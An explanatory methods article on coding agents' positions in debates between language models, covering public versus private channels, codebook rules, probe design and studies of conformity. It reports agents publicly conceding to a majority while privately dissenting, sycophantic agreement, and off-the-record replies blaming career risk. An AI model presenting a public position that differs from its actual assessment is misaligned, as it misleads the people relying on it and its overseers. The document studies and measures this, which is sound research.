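# Coding Positions and Position Change in Debates Between Language Models

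## What is coded in a debate transcript

In a debate between language models, two or more AI agents write messages to one another about a single question, usually over several rounds. Each agent is a language model, a program that produces text, with instructions that give it a role. Researchers run these debates to get better answers to factual or mathematical problems, to rehearse how stakeholders might react to a policy, or to study how agents influence one another. They can score the result if the question has a correct answer, but for a political or practical question they have only the text, and someone must decide which side each message takes before they can count anything. Social scientists call this coding, and the category a message receives is its code.

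### How a debate runs

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, used a protocol that has all the usual parts. Each run starts from a question with two possible answers, for example whether to submit a scientific manuscript now or delay it. Two agents receive roles that pull them towards different answers, such as a senior academic and a junior researcher. The agents then speak alternately for five rounds. Before each message, the model receives the question, its role and the shared history, which is simply the list of public messages so far. The new public message goes onto the end of that list:

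h(t+1) = h(t) ∥ m(t)

where h(t) is the history before speaking opportunity t, m(t) is the public message, and ∥ means "followed by". The prompt sets no goal of winning or agreeing, and it does not disclose how many turns remain.

A public turn is a message the other agents in the debate can read. A private record is any output they cannot read, such as an off-the-record reply, a private log entry, or an answer to a separate question. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues collected four outputs at every speaking opportunity, in this order: a private survey, a private free-text reply, a survey framed as public, and the public message. Only the public message entered the history. The other agent never saw the answers to the survey framed as public, so under the definition used here those answers would count as private records with a public framing.

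Because the private replies are left out of the history, they are also hidden from the agent that wrote them. In round 4, the agent receives its own public messages from rounds 1 to 3 but none of its private replies. Each private reply is therefore a new response to the public debate so far, and does not build on the earlier private replies.

### Position, change and divergence

A position is the side that an agent's output takes on the debated question. The usual codes are for, against, hedged and no position (the rules for hedged statements belong to the codebook, the written instructions for coders). Write pub(i,t) for the position in agent i's public turn at point t, and priv(i,t) for the position in its private record at the same point. Two comparisons follow:

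- Position change is a difference between two points in one channel: pub(i,s) ≠ pub(i,t), or priv(i,s) ≠ priv(i,t).
- Public–private divergence is a difference between the channels at one point: pub(i,t) ≠ priv(i,t).

A public turn from the middle of a debate and a private answer from after its end differ in both channel and time, and the agent may have read several more messages in between. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether a difference in position is due to the channel or to a change over time.

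These definitions concern outputs only. The wording of a text, the answer the agent would give to a direct question, and the model's internal representations each need their own evidence. A coder who reads a public message learns which side its wording takes. Asking the agent directly produces a new text under a new prompt, and that text may differ from the message even when no other agent has intervened. Researchers study the model's internal computations with other tools. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat off-the-record replies as a second output for comparison, "not a privileged readout of belief". A private record can be just as much a product of its prompt as a public turn is, and asking for a confidential view may even make a dissenting answer more likely.

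### Compliance and acceptance

The reason for collecting private records comes from social psychology. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) defines compliance as agreeing with a group in public while keeping one's own attitude, and acceptance as adopting the group's view in private too. An observer who sees only the public behaviour cannot tell them apart. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* (Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues, 2022) describes Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors had given an obviously wrong answer. Many participants agreed with the group. When asked about it afterwards, some were convinced that their own perception had been flawed, while others had feared the group's judgement.

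Comparing public and private answers roughly separates compliance from acceptance. Sowden and colleagues cite an Asch experiment in which people conformed on 43% of critical trials when they answered publicly and 12.5% when they answered privately, against an error rate of 1% without group pressure. Most of the effect, but not all of it, disappeared when people answered privately. Because those figures compare different groups of people, Sowden and colleagues measured both effects in the same participants. Twenty-one women judged the shade of a square on a scale from 0 to 100 after three actors had given answers about 15 points off. Relative to trials on which the actors answered correctly, the participants' judgements moved towards the actors' answers by 1.53 points when they typed in private and 4.33 points when they spoke aloud. The private shift estimates acceptance, and the additional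 2.80 points estimate compliance. The sample is small, but the same method applies directly to agents with a public and a private channel.

Herbert Kelman, whose work made the distinction standard, found early on that public and private movement can go in opposite directions. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) recounts an experiment in which schoolchildren heard a message about comic books that contradicted their views and then wrote essays. Children under strong pressure and with an assured reward supported the message most often in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed more attitude change among children who had more freedom. In Kelman's later account, compliant behaviour appears where the influencing party can observe it. He also came to think the two-way distinction was too coarse, because religious conversion and "brainwashing" seemed to change beliefs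 that still depended on outside support. He added a third process, identification, in which people adopt a view to maintain a relationship that matters to how they see themselves.

For language models, it seems safest to use "compliance" and "acceptance" to describe patterns of output. If an agent's public position moves towards the other side while its private position stays the same, the pattern is one of compliance. If both move and don't move back, it resembles acceptance. Neither pattern establishes a motive. The public and private positions are also not independent. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) begins from earlier experiments in which people's private opinions shifted towards a statement they had been made to give. The same shift can happen more mechanically in a debating agent, because its public concession is in the history when it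 is next asked for its private position.

A final vote records only one public output per agent, at the end of the debate, and a consensus count reduces those outputs to a single number. A unanimous vote can result from either persuasion or accommodation. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) criticize outcome measures on these grounds in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, arguing that sycophancy, imitation or domination by one agent can all produce agreement. In their study, annotators compared pairs of debates on city planning and politics and picked the one with better deliberation. Whether a debate reached consensus matched the annotators' choice only 51% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. The study also recorded each agent's stance from −2 to 2 in every round, which shows how positions changed before the vote. But the other agents could read those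 stances, so the stances alone cannot distinguish compliance from acceptance either.

### Private answers before and after a debate

*Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) is an early study that compared agents' private answers with the transcript of their discussion. The researchers gave national identities to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and asked them questions from international opinion surveys. Each agent first answered alone, and the researchers dropped agents whose answers did not fit the survey results for their country. Groups of five then discussed the question, with instructions either to defend their own view or to collaborate. A chat manager chose who spoke, and the discussion ended when any agent asked to stop. Each agent then answered the original question again in private.

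Baltaji and colleagues used groups that ranged from unanimous to five different answers, so they could test whether an isolated agent gives way more often than one with an ally. They coded an agent as conforming when its public position agreed with the other agents but differed from its private answers both before and after the discussion. Some agents did return to their original answer afterward. The agent that opened a discussion had an outsize influence on the group's decision, yet openers often changed their own answer before anyone else had spoken, when they had seen only the identities of the other participants. The researchers interpret this as conformity to expected opinions. Some of it could also be the ordinary variation that occurs when an agent is asked the same question twice, which the design does not measure separately.

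The numbers need more caution than the design does. A preprint of the same study, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), reports quite different results from the version in the workshop proceedings. For the condition with debate instructions:

| Measure | Proceedings | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Lone dissenters who returned to their first private answer | 46.54% | 54.05% |
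| Members of unanimous groups who changed their private answer | 28.99% | 14.53% |
| Final private answers found neither in the first private answers nor in the debate | 15.59% | 1.1% |
| Messages in which an agent claimed the wrong nationality | 3.12% | 0.018% |

Some of the study's conclusions, like its figures, differ between the preprint and the proceedings. Instructions to debate produced more false claims of nationality than instructions to collaborate in the proceedings, but far fewer in the preprint. Lone dissenters are described as holding firmly to their opinions in the proceedings, but as the agents most likely to change to the group's answer in the preprint. Anyone citing the study should say which version a figure comes from.

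The row on unanimous groups is probably the most important for measuring influence. Nobody in those groups began with an opposing answer, yet between a seventh and almost a third of the private answers changed. For lone dissenters, the share was 45.95% in the preprint and 53.46% in the proceedings. Some of the dissenters' changes may therefore be unrelated to being outnumbered. But the unanimous groups also discussed different questions, so subtracting their rate from the dissenters' rate would not reliably estimate the effect of being outnumbered.

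The coding of public positions is also a problem. An agent summarised the positions taken during discussion, and Baltaji and colleagues acknowledge occasional errors in those summaries and recommend human coding as a check. Among agents that gave the same private answer before and after discussion, their table lists the ratio of differing public positions as 0.71 in unanimous groups and 0.43 for lone dissenters. Peer pressure should make the ratio higher for lone dissenters. The column heading may be reversed, or the codes may be unreliable, and either would change what the study can support about conformity.

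Their worked example shows how such errors arise. Five agents with Bulgarian, Italian, Slovak, Polish and Spanish identities discussed whether to admit Ukraine to the European Union. The options were "Favor" and "Oppose", but two messages ended with "Accept", which someone has to map onto one of the options. The Spanish agent wrote one of these messages as a French agent, so the summary attributed a position to a French agent, although the group had none. The Italian agent opposed admission in private and then in the debate, but favoured it in private afterwards. This change between private answers is the opposite of compliance, because the agent's public position never moved towards the majority.

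### A constructed example: closing the high street

In this constructed example, two agents discuss whether a town should close its high street to cars. Agent A plays a spokesperson for the local traders, and agent B plays a transport planner. "For" and "against" refer to closing the street. Each agent writes one public message in each of five turns. A also leaves a private record.

In turns 1 and 2, A argues publicly that the shops would lose customers if the street closed, and its private records read "keep it open". B then proposes a trial. In turn 3, A writes publicly "I can support moving forward if traders are compensated" and privately "still keep it open, not worth the fight". In turn 4, A publicly asks only how the council would calculate the compensation. In turn 5, after a scheme has been proposed, A writes publicly "on those terms I back the closure", but its last two private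 records still read "keep it open". B has favoured closure throughout, so the final vote is two to nil for closure. The vote would have been the same if A's last private record had read "the scheme settles it, close the street".

The private line in turn 3 is easy to code as against. For the public line, three careful coders could reach three answers. One codes it as for, because A offers support and merely names its terms. Another codes it as hedged, because the support depends on a condition that nobody has yet met. A third codes it as against: A opposed closure in the previous turn, no compensation is on offer, and so A has not yet agreed to anything. (The phrase "moving forward" adds to the trouble, since it could refer to the trial and not to permanent closure.)

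On the first coder's reading, A has changed its public position, which now diverges from its private one. The third coder's reading shows no change and no divergence. The second coder's answer depends on whether "hedged" and "against" count as different positions. All three coded the same words, so any difference in the measured divergence comes from the coding.

Researchers obtain codes in three main ways. A forced-choice probe makes the debating agent pick its own position from a fixed list. Alternatively, a language model (called a model judge) or a human annotator reads the agents' text and assigns the codes.

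## Writing the codebook

The three coders in the high-street example disagreed because they had no rule for conditional support. A codebook settles such cases before coding starts. Researchers usually draft one, have two people apply it to a small batch of texts, discuss the disagreements, revise the wording and then make no further changes. For example, in *TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2026), two coders labelled a first set of replies from the social media platform Truth Social and discussed their differences before labelling 750 more.

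### The target

Stance detection, a branch of language processing, classifies a text by the side it takes on a given target. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021) adopts a definition in which the writer is in favour of the target, against it, or neither. The same text can receive opposite codes for different targets. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) points out that a tweet in favour of "legalization of abortion" is against the "pro-life movement". The paper also distinguishes the target being coded from the thing the writer expresses an opinion about. A tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate is about Bush, but a coder can infer that its writer is against Donald Trump.

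A message in a debate can express a position on at least two things, the debated question and the previous speaker's message. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, recorded these positions separately. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions. With each reply, a model returned a label for its agreement with the message it was answering ("NOT with the original question") and its own current answer to the original question. The other models saw only the reply.

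One of the statements debated was that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, both initially answered "completely disagree". Terra then disputed two of Inkling's reasons, but labelled its reply "strongly agree" and kept its answer of "completely disagree". The label and the answer are consistent because Terra was agreeing with Inkling's message, which rejected the statement. A researcher who treated the label as Terra's public position and the answer as its private one would wrongly record a divergence.

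It is tempting to convert one target into the other. If for is +1 and against is −1, then

position of reply = agreement with message × position of message

Ameen and colleagues coded each reply against the message directly above it, which in principle lets them work back to the original post in this way. They cannot work back past a neutral reply, so they exclude everything below one. Their model coded 24,640 of 107,873 replies (23%) as neutral. The conversion also fails if an agent rejects an argument but shares its conclusion, or if there are more than two options. In another of Qian's exchanges, Terra held that homosexuality is "not a moral issue" and Inkling that it is "morally acceptable". Inkling leaned towards disagreeing with Terra, although neither model condemned homosexuality.

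It is therefore safer to code every turn directly against the debated question and code agreement with the last speaker as a separate variable if it matters. The prompt in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, separates the two by having each agent list the agents it agrees with and then give its own decision.

The target should be a full sentence. *Capturing Stance Dynamics in Social Media* (2021) gives the example of an author who supports A and opposes B in one utterance. Similarly, someone might support a trial closure of the high street but oppose a permanent one. If the target were just "the high street", the coder would have to guess which of the two positions to code.

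### The unit

Researchers can code single arguments, whole turns, or everything an agent writes in a round. *Belief Engine* (2026) codes single arguments. A language model extracts any arguments from each message, each marked +1 or −1, and the system keeps a running stance between −1 and 1. This helps researchers find out which arguments an agent takes up, but it is a poor way to code a message's conclusion, since an agent can list three objections and still support the proposal. Under Qian's rubric, the coder first identifies the central position and does not count agreeing and disagreeing sentences.

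*From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) also codes by turn but allows several codes per turn. Its coders marked whether each turn contained any of ten categories from an established scheme for conversational argument, including agreement, objection and justification. Those categories describe a turn's role in the argument, and one turn can contain both agreement and objection. For positions, one code per turn is better because the later comparisons need a single value. If an agent speaks more than once in a round, coders can use the last position it states as its position for that round.

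Coders should code each turn by the last statement in the agent's own voice that answers the question, because agents often begin with the position they are about to reject. For example, "Closure would cut the noise, and I see why planners want it. I still vote to keep the street open" should be coded as against closure.

The codebook also has to limit what the coder reads. Ameen and colleagues show a reply that appears to support the original post but clearly opposes it when read with the message in between. Coders therefore need the earlier turns to work out what words like "that" refer to. But they shouldn't carry a position over from those turns, as one high-street coder did by marking A's offer as "against" partly because A had opposed closure a turn earlier. Doing this would hide gradual change. Coders also shouldn't see later turns or the other channel, since either could influence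 their codes.

### The categories

Content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of features in texts, requires every item to fit exactly one category. Six categories are enough for most debates: for, against, hedged, no position, off topic and unreadable.

Most coding problems arise in the middle categories. Mohammad and colleagues gave their annotators two such categories, "neutral", which required some evidence of neutrality, and "no clue". They merged the two because fewer than 1% of the tweets were neutral. That was sensible for tweets, but debating models write at length and often weigh both sides, so hedged turns are probably much more common in debates. Merging categories after a pilot is therefore better than merging them before one. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets coded as favor, against or none, 66% of the annotators' disagreements about stance were between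 none and one of the two sides. Most of the examples in a codebook should probably illustrate that boundary.

*Mawqif-XT* also puts irrelevant tweets under none. *#MeTooMA* (2019) makes relevance a separate task, and *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark with discussions among 2,788 people, has human annotations for both relevance to the topic and stance. Coding the two separately is worth the effort in debates between models, because an agent that has drifted to the lighting in the station car park is doing something different from one that lists the pros and cons of closure without taking a side. Unreadable replies should have their own code too. Qian's judge, a model from another developer, could choose "no_position" for a reply without a substantive stance and "unjudgeable" for one with too little or ambiguous evidence.

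Some studies code positions into only two categories. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss yes-or-no questions about news and moral dilemmas for three rounds. The prompt allowed agents to "express uncertainty", but the model judge could answer only YES or NO. One agent was asked whether it would be wrong for a person to stop reminding a boyfriend about his expired passport and let him miss their holiday. The agent began with yes. It was "a little less certain" after the first round and "wavering a bit more" after the second, though it still leaned towards yes, and by the end it had changed to no. If the judge coded the side the agent leaned towards, the codes would show no change for two rounds and then a switch.

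A codebook with only two categories can also distort a measure of consensus. Wan and colleagues use entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of agents on each side and a lower value means more agreement. Suppose two of four agents say yes and two hedge. With a hedged category, H is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the judge must choose between yes and no and codes both hedgers as yes, H falls to 0, which means complete consensus. Human annotators matched the expected stance in 98% of checks, but the agents had written those texts to express an assigned stance, so the result is weak evidence about texts that waver.

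A graded scale is better when the strength of a position matters and the options have a natural order. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) asks agents in a debate about rail and roads for a number from 0 to 100. This scale can record a move from 80 to 60, which two categories would miss. A graded scale doesn't work for survey questions whose options have no order, such as a choice among religions. Fine grades are also hard to recover from text. Qian used four levels of agreement, but models chose "strongly disagree" for only 9 of 7,797 replies. In two-member debates, the judge labeled about a quarter of the "leaning agree" replies as "strongly agree".

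The midpoint is also ambiguous, because 50 could mean balanced, uninformed or unwilling to answer. *B-CARE* (2026), a method for finding likely labelling errors, rates the evidence for favor, against and none separately from 0 to 3. A hedged turn could then score 2 for both favor and against, and an uncommitted turn 0 for both. A single scale would give the two turns the same score. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents pick one of the given positions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Recording position and confidence separately matters because an agent can be quite sure that a question is balanced.

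### Rules for hard cases

Coders mark support as "hedged" when it depends on a condition that hasn't been met. Coding it as "for" would treat a refusal of the current terms as consent, and coding it as "against" would miss a real change in position. Once the proposal includes the terms and the agent accepts them, the code is "for". Conditions that any version of the proposal would meet, such as "if the council votes for it", don't affect the code.

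An agent can concede points without changing its conclusion. In the university debate, Inkling accepted both of Terra's corrections and withdrew its claim that university is a fundamental right, but it still completely disagreed with the statement. Its position is unchanged, and the concession belongs in a separate field. Qian labels this kind of change "adjusted", which also covers changes of scope. But a change of scope can also change the position. For example, an agent that used to support closure and now supports it only on Sundays has moved to "hedged".

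Arguments from an assigned role count as the agent's position, because a position is a property of the output. The instruction behind them is a separate variable, and coders often can't detect it. In one of Qian's experiments, for example, a model received a private instruction to oppose the previous message without mentioning the instruction. The exception is an agent that openly separates its role from its view. "My members want me to oppose this, but I would close the street" is coded as for the closure. In debates run by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, some off-the-record replies attributed public agreement to career risk or an obligation to a sponsor. Such an explanation is not a position, so the coder still has to identify which side the reply takes.

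Politeness doesn't affect how a position is coded. When Inkling argued against "not a moral issue", it first thanked Terra for a careful distinction and agreed with part of it, but kept its own option. Harsh wording doesn't make opposition count as stronger either.

When a debating agent restates a view, it should count as the agent's position only if the agent endorses it. Mohammad and colleagues had annotators code a tweet as support even if it only repeated someone else's favourable stance. That rule doesn't suit debates, because agents often restate views they are about to attack, and Qian's hostile instruction required them to build the best case for the other side first.

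An implied position counts as a position. Mohammad and colleagues infer support for legal abortion from a tweet that says pregnant women are more than walking incubators and have rights too. Sarcasm is a special case. Under the guidelines in *MoPrO-SD* (2026), coders look for mismatches between literal meaning and tone, so "Wonderful, let's empty the shops as well as the street" is coded as against. If the intended meaning stays unclear, the turn is coded as unreadable. A separate yes-or-no field for sarcasm, as in *Mawqif-XT*, lets researchers check later whether sarcastic turns account for many of the errors.

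A turn that only asks a neutral question or reports facts is coded as having no position. An output that is missing because of a technical failure gets no code. Qian excluded failed requests and models that never replied, rather than counting them as unchanged. Researchers should never fill in either kind of gap with the agent's previous code.

### The same codes in both channels

Public turns and private records need the same target and categories. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues asked for one of the same two decision labels in both channels, followed by free text. This makes the labels comparable, although neither channel has a label for a hedged position.

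Measured divergence can be wrong when only one channel has a hedged category. Suppose, in a constructed example, that an agent's public and private outputs would receive the same code under the full codebook at each of 100 points in a debate: 40 for, 30 hedged and 30 against. True divergence is zero. Now suppose that the private question offers only "for" and "against", and that the agent answers "for" at 10 of the hedged points and "against" at the other 20.

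| Treatment of the 30 hedged public turns | Apparent divergence |
|---|---|
| Keep as a separate category | 30 of 100 |
| Count as for | 20 of 100 |
| Count as against | 10 of 100 |
| Leave out | 0 of 70 |

Leaving out the hedged turns gives the right answer here only because the public and private positions didn't diverge. In real data, it would remove the points at which an agent may be softening its public position. Researchers should include "hedged" as an option in both channels and, if they need two categories, merge it afterwards by the same rule in both. If the private answers were already collected with only two options, a coder can record which side each public turn leans toward, but the result is then a comparison of leanings.

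### A codebook for the high street

Target: "The council should permanently close the high street to cars."

The unit of coding is one public turn or one private record, and each unit gets exactly one code. The coder may read earlier public turns, but not later turns or the other channel.

| Code | The output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| For | Supports permanent closure, or accepts terms already on offer | "Close it for good." |
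| Against | Supports keeping the street open to cars | "Leave it as it is." |
| Hedged | Supports closure in part, as a trial or on an unmet condition, or finds the two sides balanced | "Close it on Sundays." |
| No position | Discusses closure without taking a side | "How many cars use it?" |
| Off topic | Concerns something else | "The car park needs new lights." |
| Unreadable | Is garbled, or has readings that lead to different codes | "Yes, no, as before." |

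Rules:

1. Code the last statement in the agent's own voice that answers the question.
2. If there is no such statement, reasons on one side imply that side unless the agent presents them as a concession.
3. Keep the code if the agent concedes reasons but not the conclusion.
4. Treat role arguments as the agent's position unless the agent disowns them.
5. Ignore courtesy and insults, and ignore other people's views unless the agent endorses them.
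6. Code clear sarcasm by its intended meaning.
7. Leave missing outputs blank, and never carry a code forward.

Applied to agent A's turns 2 to 5, the codebook gives these results:

| Turn | Public text | Code | Private text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The shops would lose customers | Against | "keep it open" | Against |
| 3 | "I can support moving forward if traders are compensated" | Hedged | "still keep it open, not worth the fight" | Against |
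| 4 | Asks how the council would calculate compensation | No position | "keep it open" | Against |
| 5 | "on those terms I back the closure" | For | "keep it open" | Against |

Turn 2 needs rule 2 because A gives a reason but doesn't state the conclusion. In turn 3, "moving forward" could mean the trial or permanent closure, but both readings are coded as hedged. The question in turn 4 could come from someone growing interested in a deal or from a determined opponent. In turn 5, A accepts the compensation scheme now on offer, so the condition no longer makes A's support hedged. The codes differ between the channels in three of the four turns, but they are on opposite sides only in turn 5.

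## Asking the agent to choose a position

The easiest way to code a debating agent's position is to use a forced-choice probe, which asks the agent to pick its position from a fixed list. Nobody has to interpret diplomatic wording, and the same question works at every turn. But a probe can't replace coding the message itself, since the agent may pick "keep it open" right after a public message that any reader would code as hedged.

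### Building the question

For the high street, a probe that follows the codebook could look like this:

> Proposal: The council should permanently close the high street to cars. Which of these is your position?
>
> 1. Close it permanently.
> 2. Keep it open to cars.
> 3. Close it only in part or on a condition, or I think the two sides are balanced.
> 4. I take no position.
>
> Reply with one number.

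The codes "off topic" and "unreadable" are missing from the list because they describe replies that fail to answer.

The options name both sides because respondents may tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for this, in which the same question about a contract clause is worded as a choice between "Valid" and "Void", as "Is this clause valid?", as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", and as "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" If "yes" is more common than "Valid", the wording may be producing some of the agreement. The "disagree" wording has a further problem, since answering "no" means that the clause is valid.

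The instruction also has to be consistent with the list of options. When the list allowed for indifference, *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of simulated users, dropped its usual instruction to pick exactly one option because it would have contradicted the list.

The order of the options also affects which one a model picks, and the effect differs between models. In *SCOPE* (2025), which tested models that are now old, the ChatGPT and LLaMA models picked the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. A fixed order could therefore produce a disagreement between debating agents that run on different models. Researchers disagree about whether models favour a place in the list or a label such as "A". *GYROval* (2026) concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns just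 text. If every option appears equally often in every place and under every label, both biases average out.

The order of the options can have little effect on averages. *Stance Drift* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.570 with the options in their original order and 0.584 with the order reversed. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) scored each item in a test of social bias under three rotations of its options. The model chose "unknown" 92.58% of the time when that option came first and about 95% of the time otherwise. Using a single fixed rotation would have misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points. But 7.8% of individual items flipped between "unknown" and a substantive answer when only the position of the options changed.

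The item-level figure matters most in a debate because researchers compare public and private positions one point at a time. If the public and private probes list the options in different orders, some flips caused by the order will look like divergence between the two positions. It seems best to use the same order for every public and private probe within a run and rotate the order between runs.

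Next, a program has to turn the reply into a code. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, asked for a verdict in double square brackets next to a short justification and extracted it with a regular expression (a text-search pattern). Searching for the bare word "yes" would be much less reliable, because it could miscode a reply such as "Yes, there are good reasons to close it, but I would keep it open". The parser should accept only the listed options in the requested format and reject a reply with two different verdicts. Researchers should also keep the raw replies so that they can easily fix parsing errors later.

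A refusal to take a position can be mistaken for a neutral one. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asked models for their stance with the options "agree", "disagree" and "neutral". Claude declined to take a stance on abortion, while a GPT model called its own stance on a climate claim neutral and then weighed the claim. The paper labelled both replies "Neutral", although only the second assessed the statement. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) discards both refusals and hedges but labels them separately, so readers can see which is more common for a given option. The high-street codebook codes a refusal to take sides as "no position" and can record the refusal in a separate field.

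If a reply is malformed, it is reasonable for researchers to retry once with the identical prompt, as long as they log the retry. Replies that still can't be parsed should be coded as missing and reported in the results. For example, if 100 probes return 60 answers against closure, 30 for it and 10 that the parser rejects, dropping the 10 gives 67% against, but the share could be anywhere from 60% to 70%. Long, hedged answers probably break a strict format more often, and if so, dropping them makes the agents look more decided than they are.

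### Offering a neutral answer

Radharapu and colleagues assembled ten datasets of questions with two defensible answers. Where human labels existed, they generally kept questions on which no more than 70% of people chose the same answer. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the questions in two ways. One prompt listed a neutral answer such as "both" or "debatable", and the other simply posed the question. These are the shares of neutral answers for the nine datasets in that comparison:

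| Questions about | Neutral answer listed | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 97% | 89% |
| Public controversies | 94% | 78% |
| Topics with conflicting evidence online | 85% | 31% |
| Moral dilemmas | 84% | 30% |
| Unsolved problems | 80% | 31% |
| Social norms | 78% | 49% |
| Personal conflicts from Reddit | 73% | 21% |
| Which hypothesis explains a story | 26% | 8% |
| Who caused an outcome | 22% | 3% |

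The unweighted averages are 71% and 38%. (For moral dilemmas the paper prints a difference of 30.24 points, but its own two figures differ by 53.49.)

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the neutral option, though. The model chose its own label when a neutral answer was listed, but in the open version it wrote freely and GPT-4o coded the text afterwards. The prompts also differed in other ways. For the Reddit conflicts, only the version with a neutral answer cast the model as an expert in social situations. Some of the gap may therefore come from GPT-4o's coding or from these other differences between the prompts.

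Listing a neutral answer also doesn't guarantee that models use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave neutral answers to 92% of the unsolved problems, but it never declared a tie when comparing two arguments about the same problems, even though it could. Radharapu and colleagues interpret such results as a loss of neutrality. But the model was judging which response was better, and someone can prefer one essay about parallel universes without having a view on whether they exist.

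Other studies differ on how much a neutral option matters. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models asked for their preferences chose "equal preference" or "depends" in 48.2% to 100% of cases. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option rarely shifted the remaining preferences by more than 5 percentage points. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different types of sources, and 11 ranked the source types in the same order whether or not they could abstain.

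These findings are compatible because a neutral option can change how many answers take a side without much changing the balance between the sides. A researcher who only wants to know which way agents lean may therefore need only two options, but measuring public–private divergence still requires the codebook's full set of positions.

### Placing the probe in the debate

An agent can produce the label together with its public message. In *iMAD* (2025), the opposing debater returns a short argument and one selected option in a single output. This requires no separate query, and the label clearly belongs to that message. But having to name an option may change the message, since it leaves the agent less room to be vague. If the other agents see the label, it is also part of the public turn.

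Asking for the agent's position in a separate call doesn't change its public message, and the answer can be kept private. However, this requires an extra request, and the answer may differ from the message simply because the model generated twice. Making the call before the public turn prevents that turn's message from affecting the answer. If the call comes afterward with the message in its prompt, the message can affect the answer, but the answer then refers to the same state of the debate that the other agents see.

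Probe answers should normally stay out of the history. Otherwise they become part of the debate, and agents may respond to their own earlier answers. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found that agents running on one model gave in to a wrong majority on 8% of questions when they could see their earlier answer and on 89% when they couldn't.

A single answer per probe hides how close the choice was. Repeated samples give a share, such as 14 of 20 answers against closure. If the model's provider exposes token probabilities, researchers can instead take the probability of each option's label and average it over R option orders:

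p(k) = (1/R) × Σ P(r,k)

where P(r,k) is the probability of the label that stands for option k in order r. Suppose a probe with two options gives "for" a probability of 0.70 in one order and 0.40 in the other. A single answer would most likely be "for" in the first order and "against" in the second, while the average of 0.55 shows that the agent is nearly undecided. *Whose Facts Win?* measures probabilities in this way, with numbers as labels and all six orders of its three options.

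If a model is about to refuse, most of the probability lies on words outside the list of options, and rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1 hides this. Researchers should therefore report the options' total probability before rescaling. The probabilities are also measured before the agent does any reasoning, so they may not match the answer it would give after writing an argument.

### Private, public and shared lines

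Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, put public and private positions into one reply. In their main task, five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates. A briefing that all of them read favours the weaker candidate, while the agents' private notes, taken together, favour the stronger one. In each of three rounds, an agent writes exactly three lines:

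- PRIVATE: its "genuine recommendation", which nobody else sees.
- PUBLIC: the recommendation the panel sees.
- SHARE: one private note to disclose, or none.

However, most of the private answers in the data come from a separate call, and the researchers use the PRIVATE line only when that call returns no answer. A task with five agents takes 35 calls, including those for the independent answers before discussion.

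Their reason is that a model may adjust its private answer to fit the public one it has just given. This is a little puzzling, because the printed format puts PRIVATE before PUBLIC. Their comparison of the two methods is also evidence against this, since the private answer in the joint reply more often had not yet moved to the majority. This may be because the joint prompt repeats the agent's previous recommendation, while the separate call in the hiring task does not.

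The choice of method affects the results because of how the study counts withholding and internalization. A round counts as withholding if the agent's previous private answer differed from the majority and its new public answer matches the majority. It also counts as internalization if the new private answer matches the majority. "Withholding" therefore includes agents that the discussion persuaded. If c is the withholding rate and a is the share of withholding rounds that also count as internalization, only c × (1 − a) of the opportunities to dissent end in public–private divergence.

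The study uses these rates to predict when a team can recover from a wrong majority. In its model, a small correct minority grows by a factor of 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ per round, where γ is the net rate at which agents that face dissent move to the correct answer. The factor exceeds 1 only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

The paper uses a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6 for illustration, which gives a c* of about 0.55. If a different probe lowered the estimate of a to 0.25 and γ stayed the same, c* would be about 0.71. A team with a withholding rate c of 0.6 would then be classified as "can recover" instead of "cannot recover" because of the question format. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of a depends on the method, while their estimate of c is more stable.

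Across nine models, telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. In a follow-up with four models and neither instruction, the researchers replaced every public answer with the agent's private answer. This improved the result of discussion only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched.

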